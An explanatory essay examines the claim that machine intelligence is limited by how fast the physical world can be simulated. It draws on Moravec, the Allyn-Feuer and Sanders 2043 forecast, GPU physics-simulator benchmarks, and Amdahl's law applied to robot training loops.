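# Whether machine intelligence is limited by how fast it can simulate the physical world

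## What the claim says and where it comes from

Engineers teach many machines physical skills in simulation. A program computes how a robot or a car would move in response to given commands, and a learning algorithm trains on the results before anyone risks the real hardware. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this practice that a machine can learn and plan in the physical world only as fast as it can simulate that world, and that a shortage of fast, accurate simulation will hold AI back.

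The claim has no single author and no settled name. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an optimistic version in *The Universal Robot* (1991), saying that household robots would learn quickly once they could rehearse their work in a simulated copy of the house. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed slow real-world practice as one of ten obstacles to an AI that could do nearly all human work. Blunter versions circulate on blogs and discussion forums.

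### The terms, with a robot that learns to cook

*Simulation* means computing, step by step, how a physical situation would unfold from a starting state and a set of actions. For a robot making an omelette, the starting state is the position and velocity of the pan, the eggs and the robot's arm, and the actions are the commands to its motors. The program uses these to compute the situation a fraction of a second later, then repeats the calculation from there. One simulated run of a sequence of actions, such as everything from cracking the first egg to putting the omelette on a plate, is called a *rollout*.

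Two kinds of program can do the computing. A *physics engine* applies equations of motion and contact that people have written by hand, so someone must have specified how an egg slides on hot steel. A *world model* learns regularities from data and predicts what follows from a state and an action, either as images or in an internal representation. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, which greatly affects how much computing the robot cook will need.

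A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. *Reinforcement learning* is learning a policy by trial and error, with a score for each outcome. If the robot burns the omelette, it gets a low score, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to the burning less likely next time. *Planning* is choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several candidates. Before tilting the pan, the robot computes one rollout in which it tilts now and another in which it waits ten seconds, then chooses the action with the better predicted result.

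Learning and planning both use rollouts, but at different times. A learner can run millions of them beforehand, on as many computers as its owner will pay for, and the resulting policy may not need a simulator in the kitchen. A planner needs only a few rollouts, but it has to run them while the egg is setting.

### Moravec's rehearsing robot

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, expected general-purpose robots to come in generations, each with far more computing power than the last. In his example, a first-generation robot (2000–2010) makes Beef Stroganoff in a kitchen by following a fixed list of steps. If it bangs its elbow while chopping, its owner must find it another place to work or ask the software manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation robot (2010–2020) has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the left hand instead of the right, and each alternative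 has a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weight of whatever the robot has just done, and completing a task efficiently raises it. This is reinforcement learning in a real kitchen, and Moravec thought teaching robots this way would be "very tedious".

His remedy was the third generation of robots, which he dated to 2020–2030. These would carry a "software world-modeler", which required "another big increase in computer power". Before preparing a meal, the robot would simulate the whole job many times. If its simulated elbow hit a simulated cabinet, the program would adjust the same weights as it would after a real collision. After the meal, the robot could replay what it had done and try variations.

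The passage on the world-modeler gives no figure for its speed, but one can work it out from the example. If the dish takes an hour and the owner orders it ten hours ahead, the simulator must run at five times real time (a real-time factor of five) to fit in fifty rehearsals. A simulator running in real time would fit in only ten, though even those would help the robot avoid some collisions with the cabinet.

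Moravec thought simulators needed more knowledge as well as more computer power. A robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen can see the counters but not what is in the cupboards or how hard a faucet knob is to turn. Somebody has to put such knowledge into the simulator, and he expected that to occupy a large community of patient researchers. Twelve years later, Moravec's (2003) Encyclopædia Britannica article, *robotics*, moved the third generation to 2040 and expanded its simulator to model cultural facts, such as what an object is for and where it belongs, and psychological ones, such as what the people in the house want. Thousands of programmers would have to build it, with help from robots sent out to gather experience. Moravec thus anticipated the later complaints that simulators are too slow and lack knowledge, but he treated both problems as work to be done on the way to human-level machines.

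### The soufflé argument

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote their essay for a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest asked how likely it was that by 2043 people could quickly and affordably train AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders capped the cost at $25 an hour and required deployment at scale. They split the outcome into ten events, gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it, and multiplied the probabilities.

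The second event on their list is that AI learns faster than humans. They argue that people learn almost everything important in sequence and in real time, by acting, seeing what happens, and acting again. Skilled work takes twenty or thirty years to learn this way. A faster computer may learn more from each result, but it does not make the result come sooner. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving after each, needs as long as a human chef would. If hardware for human-scale models appears only shortly before 2043, as they expect, and the models then need as long to learn as people do, AI chemists and lawyers would arrive around 2073.

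The paper says sequential training "could absolutely power an AGI revolution", but not by the contest's deadline. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human ability.) It also concedes that machines have a large advantage. Once one system has finished its chemistry degree, its owners can copy it and send the copies to every subfield at once, so the slow training happens once per skill rather than once per worker, as it does for people.

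They describe three ways in which developers might take the slow loop out of training:

- build realistic simulations of the tasks and let the AI practise in them;
- record people at work on a huge scale, and train on the recordings as language models train on text;
- let many robots practise in the real world at once, all updating one shared model.

Simulation is therefore one of three ways around the limit. The third is to run many robots in parallel, but a hundred robots may then bake a hundred soufflés from one bad recipe before anyone corrects it. That does little harm if the aim is to compare a hundred ratios of egg to flour, but much more if each attempt depends on what the last one revealed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders picture most skills as trees of subskills, with many branches that robots could explore in parallel and a few long ones that they could not.

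They put the chance of a sufficient breakthrough by 2043, by any route, at 40%, and add that this may be too high. Their main evidence is that game-playing programs learned more from playing themselves than from even the best collections of human games. They extend this from board games to catering by analogy, and the 40% is their judgement.

The table uses the forecast's ten estimates to show how much each affects the total. The last column divides the total by each estimate in turn, which gives the forecast if that one event were certain and the other nine estimates stayed the same.

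| Event by 2043 | Estimate | Total if this event were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.67% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 0.67% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 0.87% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.57% |
| No delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.44% |
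| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.57% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.42% |

The ten estimates multiply to 0.40%. Raising the learning estimate from 40% to 100% brings the product to 1.0%. Perfect simulation could raise it no further on these numbers, since the 40% already includes the chance that recordings or parallel robots make learning fast enough without simulation. Setting the running-cost estimate to 100% instead would add several times as much. If the other nine estimates are too low, the absolute gain from faster learning is larger, but the product still grows by a factor of 2.5. However, the estimates are conditional on one another, and a world with superb simulators might also have better algorithms and better robots. Even so, the essay that argues most carefully for slow real-world learning does not treat it as the chief obstacle.

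### The bluntest version

In October 2025, ActorNightly, a pseudonymous user of the forum Hacker News, wrote that general intelligence requires "the ability to simulate reality faster than reality", and put it about a century away. The argument is more about planning than learning. To deal with a person, the machine must compute what that person will do before they do it, with enough time left to simulate several alternatives and choose between them. The commenter argued that chaotic processes such as brains have no good mathematical shortcut, and guessed that simulating a single brain would take six warehouses of Google's AI chips.

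This is an anonymous opinion with no calculation to check, but it is useful because it states the assumption openly. Another user replied that AI models already forecast the weather, which is also chaotic, with about 1% of the resources of conventional supercomputer simulation. The reply doesn't address brains, but it does give a counterexample to the inference that a chaotic system can't be approximated with little computation.

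### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the reasoning that these writers share in part runs as follows.

1. Acting well in the physical world requires knowing the results of many actions that one has not yet tried.
2. Real experience arrives at one second per second.
3. So learning or planning faster than that requires simulation that outruns events.
4. Simulation that is both fast enough and accurate enough is missing for most tasks that matter.

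Therefore simulation limits machine intelligence.

Nobody quoted here defends all four steps in this form. Moravec would have accepted most of them for the robots of 1991 and expected the fourth to stop being true later.

The first premise has some formal support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that handles a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, and never falls too far short of the best possible performance, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices. If the robot cook is offered two goals, the one it pursues indicates which outcome its policy treats as likelier, and with enough such choices an observer can reconstruct how the kitchen responds to each action. The original theorem allows for chance in the environment but assumes that the agent observes its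 surroundings completely and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information for the reconstruction.

The theorem establishes that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent computes rollouts when it acts or that it learned the model in a simulator. A cook can also gain such knowledge by breaking ten thousand eggs. The result therefore supports the first premise but neither supports nor weakens the third.

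The second premise sounds like a truism, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2019) stated it as one in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*: "You can't run the real world faster than real time." He was talking about how much practice reinforcement learning needs. A program needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play on Atari video games to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes, and OpenAI's robot hand used 10,000 years of simulation to handle a Rubik's cube. That much practice is acceptable in a game, which runs fast and on many machines at once, but not in real traffic.

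Yet the premise applies to each body, and one learner can draw on many bodies at once. A hundred robots in a hundred kitchens collect a hundred seconds of experience per second. In practice, the limit is often lower than the physical one. According to humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, a summary of a 2026 talk by an Nvidia researcher, collecting data by steering robots remotely is limited to 24 hours a day and in practice yields about three. Nvidia responded, according to the same summary, by training a system first on 20,000 hours of video from a human point of view, with no robot data, and then adding 50 hours from sensor gloves and four hours of remote steering. The resulting system could reportedly sort cards and handle syringes, though a summary of a company's talk is thin evidence of how well it did so. The approach is still an example of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's second exit,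 and each such example makes the word "requires" in the third premise harder to defend.

The third premise also combines two different demands. For learning, "outruns events" can mean that a thousand slow simulations, run side by side, produce more practice than one kitchen could. For planning, it has to mean that the machine finishes predicting what will happen to a particular omelette before that omelette burns. A thousand slow simulators don't help with that if each finishes late. LeCun accepted that planning involves simulation ("To plan ahead, we simulate the world"), but he wanted the simulator to be learned. In the driving experiment he presented, a model learned from overhead video of a highway how the cars around a vehicle move. The researchers then trained a driving policy inside that model, and the policy needed no planning on the road.

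Bits and Bobs' *The long pole of runaway AI is an accurate simulation* (2025) comes closest to stating the fourth premise. In software teams' jargon, a project's long pole is the task that determines when the whole project finishes. The post contrasts web-page components, where a computer can immediately render the code and check what appears on the screen, with complex phenomena in which many things interact. AI improves quickly at making web-page components because the feedback is quick. The post concedes that simulation is already good enough in some fields, including protein folding.

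The technology writer Kevin Kelly adds a reason to expect the shortage to last. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that a simulation can be faster than its subject only because it omits something, and that reality outpaces any complete copy of itself. He had already written in *Thinkism*, a 2008 Technium essay aimed mainly at the hope of instant scientific discovery, that people must test their models at the pace of the thing modelled. Kelly seems right about omission, but the point supports his conclusion less than he suggests, because an omission matters only if the missing part would have changed the choice of action. An omelette simulator, for example, can leave out every molecule and still teach a robot when to tilt the pan.

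Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* treats that as the main difficulty. To decide what a rocket simulator can safely ignore, its builders must already know how rockets fail, and they learn much of this by launching them. If this is correct, the fourth premise is mostly about accuracy, and a faster computer would only partly help.

### What it takes to be a bottleneck

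Even if all four premises held, the conclusion would need one more step. Simulation might be scarce and still not be what sets the pace. A *bottleneck* is the input whose improvement would speed up the whole most, while improving the others would do little. Computer scientists have a standard way to test for one, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl gave in 1967 for machines with several processors:

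speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the part of the work that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part runs. The rest of the work, which accounts for 1 − f of the original time, takes as long as before.

Suppose a team needs 100 days to get the robot making omelettes reliably. Practice takes 60 of those days, and the other 40 go to repairing the gripper, writing the scoring rules and testing in a real kitchen. If the team moves the practice into a simulator that runs 30 times faster, those 60 days shrink to two and the project takes 42 days. The formula gives the same speedup, 1/(0.4 + 0.6/30), or about 2.4. Even an infinitely fast simulator would leave the other 40 days, limiting the speedup to 2.5.

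If 95 of the 100 days were practice, the same simulator would make the project about twelve times faster, and even an infinitely fast one would make it only twenty times faster. Whether simulation limits machine intelligence therefore depends on how much of the work is practice or prediction that a simulator could take over, and how much faster that part could still become. Both differ from task to task. The omelette team now spends 40 of its 42 days on other work, so it would gain almost nothing from a faster simulator. It could gain a great deal from a more accurate one if it spends those 40 days finding out in a real kitchen where the simulator was wrong.

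## How simulation speed is measured

The omelette team's simulator made practice 30 times faster. A simulator can do this by running one simulated kitchen at 30 times real speed or by running 30 side by side at ordinary speed. Both give the team 30 hours of practice per hour, but only the single fast kitchen can simulate an hour's cooking from start to finish in two minutes.

Engineers usually express a simulator's speed as its *real-time factor*:

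real-time factor = simulated seconds / wall-clock seconds

A simulation with a real-time factor of 1 runs as fast as reality, and one with a factor above 1 runs faster. Körber, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that whether a factor above 1 is useful depends on the application. A simulation that mirrors a working machine generally gains nothing from running faster than the machine, but a faster simulation lets a learning algorithm finish its training sooner.

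The real-time factor of one scene, followed from start to finish, is its *single-world speed*. The simulated seconds produced per wall-clock second, summed over all the scenes running in parallel, are the *aggregate speed*. Gupta and Rohilla (2026), in *Alloy*, a paper on a physics engine for robots that handle cloth, cables and liquids, give aggregate speed in this form. Many other developers quote steps (or "frames") per second, and a reader needs two more numbers to convert them:

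aggregate speed = steps per second × length of a step

single-world speed = aggregate speed / number of scenes

The amount of time simulated depends on the length of each step as well as the number of steps. A million 10-millisecond steps simulate 10,000 seconds, while a million steps of 1.25 milliseconds, Alloy's default for scenes with robots, simulate 1,250 seconds.

### What happens in one step

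In each step, a physics engine first adds up the forces from gravity and the motors. It then finds objects that touch or overlap (collision detection). A contact solver computes the forces that stop those objects from passing through one another and the friction between them. Finally, the engine updates every velocity and position.

Contact is often the slowest part to compute. In a stack of 27 cubes, three by three by three, there are 351 pairs of cubes, and the engine has to rule out the pairs that are too far apart to touch. While the stack is intact, 54 pairs of faces touch. The force at each face depends on the forces at its neighbours, so the solver typically starts with a guess and improves it over repeated passes. Fewer passes take less time, but Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)*, the documentation of an engine discussed below, warns that too few can make the simulation inaccurate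 or unstable.

Longer steps also save time, since the engine needs fewer of them per simulated second. Stiff contacts limit the step length because they push back so hard and so briefly that a long step misses the push. Alloy similarly limits how long its separate solvers, such as those for the robot and the cloth it is holding, can go between exchanging forces. The longest allowed interval is proportional to √(m/k), where m is the effective mass at the contact and k is its stiffness. If the contact is a hundred times as stiff, the longest allowed interval is a tenth as long.

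Körber and colleagues ran four simulators with time steps from 1 to 64 milliseconds. In one scene, a robot arm stacks small cylinders, placed so that a slight error knocks others over. They conclude that a higher real-time factor always means lower precision, and that precision need only be good enough for the task.

### Why many scenes run at once

Each step in a rollout can't begin until the previous one has finished, so extra processors can't work on different steps at the same time. They can share the work within a step, but simulating one robot arm with seven joints involves little work to divide. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units, each slower than the core of an ordinary processor, and a single arm would leave most of them idle. Simulating thousands of arms, each in its own scene, keeps them in use. The scenes don't affect one another, so the graphics processor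 can advance all of them by one step together, and up to a point a larger batch takes only a little longer than a small one.

According to Google DeepMind's documentation, MuJoCo minimizes the time for one step, while MuJoCo Warp maximizes the total number of steps per second across all scenes. MuJoCo is a widely used engine that runs on ordinary processors, and Warp is a version that Google DeepMind and Nvidia develop for Nvidia's graphics cards. The developers expect a single step to take longer in Warp than in MuJoCo. They suggest Warp for reinforcement learning and MuJoCo for controlling a robot in real time.

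A computer's main processor still affects simulation speed when the physics runs on a graphics card. *Isaac Lab* (Nvidia, 2025), a report on the company's own robot-training software, describes a test in which a simulated arm learns to open a drawer. A workstation with one gaming card was almost as fast as a server with two professional cards, largely because the workstation's processor had much faster individual cores and parts of the program could use only one core.

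Running more scenes at once also slows each one down. Gupta and Rohilla ran 64 copies of a single scene on one Nvidia L4 card, for several different scenes. Total simulation speed would have grown 64-fold if every copy had kept its original speed. It grew about 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet on a table and 13-fold for pouring 200 millilitres of water. Each arm therefore ran at about 61% of its speed alone, each sheet at 31% and each pour at 20%. The developers tested their own engine, with one run for each data point.

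### What one graphics card can do

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of seven simulators on the same computer, which has one RTX 5070, a gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The simulators ran in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the timing covers only the physics, without producing images. In one of the two speed tests, each scene contains a Franka arm, a seven-jointed robot common in laboratories, that receives random commands. This test measures speed with as many scenes as each simulator can support.

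Genesis, an open-source simulator, made 11.124 million steps a second at its maximum of 131,072 scenes. Multiplying by the 0.01 seconds simulated in each step gives an aggregate speed of about 111,000, or 31 hours of robot time every second. Dividing that by the number of scenes gives a single-world speed of about 0.85, so each simulated arm moves more slowly than a real one. The card would take nearly 12 seconds to simulate ten seconds of motion in all 131,072 scenes, so a prediction of where a real arm would be in ten seconds would arrive nearly two seconds late.

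The table gives the same conversion for the six simulators that could run the arm.

| Simulator | Arm scenes | Steps per second | Aggregate speed | Single-world speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 131,072 | 11,124,000 | 111,000 | 0.85 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 3,541,000 | 35,400 | 0.068 |
| MJX | 524,288 | 1,905,000 | 19,100 | 0.036 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 1,851,000 | 18,500 | 0.56 |
| ManiSkill | 32,768 | 149,000 | 1,490 | 0.045 |
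| MuJoCo Playground | 131,072 | 135,000 | 1,350 | 0.010 |

Every arm in the table runs slower than real time, partly because the graphics card is filled to its limit. With fewer scenes, each may run faster, as in Alloy. Simulating a single arm faster than real time is not hard. *Toward the use of proxies for efficient learning manipulation and locomotion strategies* (Ménager, Peyron and Duriez, 2023) draws on the benchmark by Körber and colleagues for a comparison in which a simulator of rigid robots, at the slow end of the range, simulates ten hours of practice in one hour without filling a graphics card with copies. The user can run a few scenes quickly or many slowly, and the published figure usually comes from running many.

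The ranking of the simulators also varies between tests. The developer of *nanoG1*, a program that trains a humanoid robot to walk, timed several engines on that robot, using a larger card and steps of 4 milliseconds. MuJoCo Warp ran 4.0 million steps a second and Genesis ran 2.3 million. On the Franka arm, Genesis had been three times as fast as MuJoCo Warp. The developer was promoting a specialized engine that ran faster than both, at 7.25 million steps a second, but had no obvious reason to favour one rival over the other.

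### What contact does to the figure

The other speed test by Zhang and colleagues drops a stack of 27 cubes onto the ground in every scene. Genesis runs 22,340 steps a second in this test, an aggregate speed of about 223, which is roughly one five-hundredth of its speed with the arm. Most of the loss comes from running 64 times fewer scenes, 2,048 instead of 131,072. Each scene also runs about eight times more slowly.

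Memory is part of the reason so few scenes fit. According to the Google DeepMind documentation, users should reserve memory in advance for the largest number of contacts they expect, and both memory use and computing time grow with that number. MuJoCo Warp can put motionless objects "to sleep" and leave them out of much of the calculation, so a kitchen full of undisturbed pans can take less computation than one where everything is sliding about.

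The next table gives the results for the cubes. Its last column comes from a separate test of accuracy, described below.

| Simulator | Cube scenes | Aggregate speed | Single-world speed | Error in the ball test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrona | 262,144 | 4,810 | 0.018 | 211.60 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4,096 | 4,720 | 1.15 | 5.40 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 2,048 | 1,660 | 0.81 | 4.23 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4,096 | 738 | 0.18 | 2.52 cm |
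| Genesis | 2,048 | 223 | 0.11 | 4.78 cm |
| MJX | 512 | 53 | 0.10 | 3.97 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 256 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 3.38 cm |

Isaac Lab is about 21 times as fast as Genesis here, though it was six times slower with the arm. MuJoCo Playground runs only about 30 steps a second across all 256 scenes combined. Even this aggregate speed is below real time, so a team could collect experience faster with one real set of cubes.

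### Whether the faster simulators are less accurate

To test accuracy, Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a wooden ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide. They measured the sizes, masses and friction of the parts and entered these values in every simulator. They recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds in 16 real trials and 16 simulated scenes. To compute the error, they paired each simulated cube with a real one in the way that minimised the total distance, then averaged the distances between the pairs, ignoring height.

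ManiSkill was the most accurate, with an average error of 2.52 centimetres. Madrona was off by 211.6 centimetres on a board 60 centimetres across, because its cubes had too little friction and kept sliding.

The table shows some evidence of a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The two fastest simulators in the cube test have the two largest errors, and the rank correlation between speed and error is about 0.7. But seven simulators are too few to rule out chance, and Madrona's result looks more like a fault in how its solver handles friction than accuracy given up for speed. Without Madrona, the correlation falls to about 0.5.

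Other comparisons in the table suggest that speed and accuracy don't simply trade off. ManiSkill is more accurate than Genesis and three times as fast with the cubes. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill both run on Nvidia's PhysX engine, yet one has twice the error of the other. MJX and MuJoCo Playground both use MuJoCo's physics and have similar errors, but MJX is more than a hundred times as fast. So much of the variation probably comes from how developers packaged and configured an engine, and a better-written program could be faster without losing accuracy.

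The errors also contain some noise. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, scenes that began identically ended with their cubes more than four centimetres apart on average, so a gap of one or two centimetres between simulators is modest by comparison. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order in different scenes, which changes the rounding, and collisions amplify the tiny differences. In Genesis and MJX, all 16 scenes ended the same way, so these two simulators could not have matched all 16 real trials if those trials differed from one another.

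The ball test by Zhang and colleagues does not isolate the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because that would require varying only the step length and the number of solver passes in a single simulator. Their results do show that a simulator's high aggregate speed is little indication of its accuracy.

### "430,000 times faster than reality"

In December 2024 a group of university and industry researchers released the physics simulator Genesis, claiming that it ran 430,000 times faster than real time. Slashdot's *New Physics Sim Trains Robots 430,000 Times Faster Than Reality*, which quotes a report by the technology site Ars Technica, presented this as the speed at which robots could practise tasks. The Genesis GitHub page gives a speed of over 43 million frames per second for simulating a Franka robot arm on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card. If each frame is a step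 of 0.01 seconds, 43 million frames per second would simulate 430,000 seconds per real second.

This must be the combined speed of many scenes. If a single arm had produced it, each step would have taken about 23 billionths of a second, which is less time than a graphics card takes to fetch one number from its main memory. The speed of each scene can't be calculated without knowing how many there were. With 30,000 scenes, each would have run at about 14 times real time, and with 430,000, at exactly real time.

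The speed figure given at Genesis's release came from a scene that was easy to compute. In a later benchmark report, the Genesis team explains that the scene was the Franka arm in a static setting, and treats arms that move at random, collide or grasp things as separate cases. The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* says that the speed applied to simple simulations.

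Stone Tao, a developer of the competing simulator ManiSkill, published a critical blog post soon afterwards. On Hacker News, pipe2devnull summarized it as saying that Genesis had beaten its rivals on speed by simulating simpler situations than they did. Tao corrected this in a reply, saying that the Genesis team had probably tested the simulators on the same scenes, but that users could learn nothing useful from those scenes. He argued that the speed of simulating a robot arm that touches nothing, at low accuracy, doesn't indicate the speed for a task such as picking up a cup. He expected Genesis to run much slower when a program was learning such a task.

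The Genesis report contains a section answering a blog post that called the simulator 150 times slower than claimed. The criticism shows that the headline speed of 430,000 times real time was a poor guide to real tasks. But even if the critic was right, dividing that speed by 150 still leaves an aggregate speed of nearly 2,900 times real time, or about four months of experience per hour.

Nvidia's Jim Fan, who said he had played a minor part in the project, gave a lower figure, writing that one hour of computing gives a robot ten years of training experience. That corresponds to about 88,000 times real time, whereas the headline speed of 430,000 times real time would give 49 years per hour. Fan may have been allowing for the time that learning takes, or he may have chosen a round number. His figure is closer than the headline to the result of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which used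 moving arms and a less powerful card and works out at a little under 13 years per hour.

In *The role of simulation in scalable robotics*, Genesis AI, which develops a successor called Genesis World 1.0, now claims a gain of about a hundredfold for testing robots' policies. The earlier figure of 430,000 was for a different job, so the lower number doesn't mean that the software became slower. A robotics team may well benefit more from a hundredfold gain on work it actually does.

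### Cameras and learning

The speeds above don't include rendering, the computation of what a camera would show. A robot cook, for example, needs images to see the pan. The *Isaac Lab* report says that when a task needs images, rendering usually takes more computing than the physics.

Alloy's developers measured how quickly one L4 card could produce depth images, in which each pixel records a distance, for 1,024 scenes at once. At 64 by 64 pixels, the card made up to 70,786 images a second, or 69 per scene. At 256 by 256 pixels, it made about 4,100, or four per scene. If the robot needs 30 images per simulated second, the single-world speed is at most 2.3 with the smaller images and 0.13 with the larger ones. Simulating the physics would lower these speeds further, since the card only rendered images during this test.

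Some speed figures include the time spent on learning as well as on simulation. Nvidia reports that eight professional cards run over 1.6 million steps a second while a Franka arm learns to open a drawer, and over 900,000 while a robot hand learns to grasp and lift objects. Multiplying these figures by 0.01, as for GPUSimBench, would be wrong, both because they include learning time and because each step is one decision by the policy, during which the engine may take several physics steps. They are closer to what a robotics team would experience, though, because a team that trains a robot has to spend time on learning too.

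### When the material bends

All the speeds for arms and cubes assume rigid objects. Simulating soft material, such as an egg, can be slower by several orders of magnitude. Engineers often simulate it with the *finite element method*, which divides the material into many small pieces and computes how each one deforms and pushes on its neighbours.

Ménager and colleagues describe a soft robot that learns to move in 10,000 attempts of 3.6 seconds each, or ten hours of simulated time. The simulation took 50 hours, a real-time factor of 0.2, even though engineers had already simplified the model. This doesn't include any time for learning. A real robot could make the same attempts in ten hours. It would also need resetting and repairs, but the simulator has lost its main advantage, which is speed.

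They then timed a four-legged silicone robot, which moves by inflating cavities in its body. The full model has 34,000 points, and each step took about five seconds on a quad-core computer. Lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.03 seconds barely changed the computing time per step, so the real-time factor tripled from 0.002 to 0.006. Even at 0.006, ten hours of simulated practice would take ten weeks. A mathematically reduced version of the model reached factors between 0.06 and 0.17.

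The researchers gained more speed by replacing the silicone body with a skeleton of bending beams. This simplified model ran about 250 times as fast as the full model and reached a factor of 1.51 with the longest step. A policy that learned to walk in the simplified model moved the robot 5.52 millimetres forward, and the same gait moved it 5.25 millimetres in the full model. The researchers did not try the gait on the physical robot, so the 5% difference measures only how closely the two simulations agree.

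Newer software simulates soft materials on graphics cards, and Alloy can combine a robot arm, a towel and a glass of water in the same scene. In its developers' own test, the force of still water on a wall came within about 1.1% of the textbook value, although pouring water is harder to simulate accurately. Independent figures are scarcer. The best current comparison of simulators for robots, by Zhang and colleagues, covers robot arms but not deformable objects or fluids.

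## Whether simulated experience limits the speed of learning

A simulator's speed determines how quickly a learning algorithm receives experience. The time a robot takes to learn its job also depends on how much experience the algorithm needs and how long the algorithm takes to process it.

### The training loop

Most training in simulation repeats three steps. The program runs the current policy in many scenes at once, records each robot's observations, actions and scores, and then uses the scores to adjust the policy. A common algorithm for this is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which changes the policy only a little in each round. In the driving simulators that *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, PPO updates the policy once the parallel scenes have together filled a buffer with experience.

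If each step waits for the one before it, then:

training time = number of rounds × (simulation time per round + update time per round)

A faster simulator reduces only the simulation time. The share of each round that simulation takes is f in Amdahl's law. Developers can also speed up the update, run it while the simulator produces the next batch, or find an algorithm that needs fewer rounds.

### When simulation takes most of the time

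Denker and Gepperth (2026) timed the same training with and without physics in *CRoSS*, a set of benchmark tasks for robots that learn several skills in succession. A simulated arm with seven joints learns to move its hand to a target point. In the full version, the simulator Gazebo computes the arm's motion at ten times real time. The reduced version uses only geometry. When the policy chooses a direction, the program moves the hand ten centimetres that way, ignoring inertia and collisions.

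Training and evaluation on ten such tasks took about 33.5 hours with physics and 42 minutes without. On another eight tasks, in which the policy sets the joint angles one after another, removing the physics cut the time from 10 hours 55 minutes to 40 minutes. The physics and the accompanying sensor readings and messages between programs therefore took about 98% of the time on the first set and 94% on the second. By Amdahl's law, making all of that ten times faster would have cut the total time to about four hours for the first set and about 1 hour 42 minutes for the second.

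This is weaker support than it seems for the claim that simulation limits learning, because Denker and Gepperth found the results of the two versions indistinguishable. The physics had therefore contributed nothing to what the arm learned. An arm that reaches through empty air doesn't need a contact solver. Simulation was the bottleneck on these tasks because Gazebo was computing things the policy didn't need.

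Fast practice also didn't stop the arm from forgetting, a problem unrelated to simulation. The arm could learn each of the ten hand-movement tasks perfectly when trained on that task alone, but when it learned all ten in succession, it forgot most of the earlier ones. At the end it succeeded on about 11% of attempts if the algorithm kept a small store of past experience, and on 39% with the largest store. Finishing in 42 minutes instead of 33.5 hours does let researchers test more remedies for forgetting.

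Other tasks do need the physics. In *CRESSim-Neo*, Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) present a simulator for surgical robots, whose tools push and lift soft tissue and suck up blood. They timed it on one RTX 4090 graphics card, both while it only advanced the scenes and while PPO also trained a policy on them. On most of the tasks with tissue or fluid, training ran at close to the speed of simulation alone, so the policy updates added little time. If training runs at 90% of that speed, for example, simulation takes 90% of the time, and a faster simulator could speed up training by as much as ten times.

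The tasks also differ greatly in how much computing they need. The simulation of balancing a pole on a cart ran at 2.03 million steps a second, with 8,192 scenes in parallel. The simulation of pushing a soft object ran at 8,860 steps a second, and adding scenes beyond about 512 made it almost no faster. At these speeds, 100 million steps of practice would take 49 seconds with the pole and more than three hours with the soft object.

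Ou and colleagues tested only speed, not how well the policies performed. They simulated soft material with a method that is faster than the finite element method but, they concede, handles rigid contacts less faithfully than an engine such as MuJoCo. A team that needed more accuracy would probably find simulation taking an even larger share of its time. The complaint that simulators are too slow is therefore justified for work with soft materials.

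### When the policy update takes longer

Since Nvidia's Isaac Gym appeared in 2021, many teams have run the physics and the learning on the same graphics card. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) moved the physics back to the computer's main processor and left the graphics card free for learning. This barely changed training time with PPO, a learning algorithm that has to wait for fresh experience before each update. Training took about 109 minutes, compared with 111 to 121 minutes for a system that did everything on the graphics card.

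Other algorithms can learn from experience that an earlier version of the policy collected. The simulator can then work on the next batch while the graphics card is still processing the last one, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per round ≈ the longer of simulation time and update time + time to exchange data

Jia and colleagues used such algorithms to train simulated robots 3 to 10 times as fast as existing systems did on the same workstation. They compared whole systems, so differences other than this overlap may account for some of the speedup.

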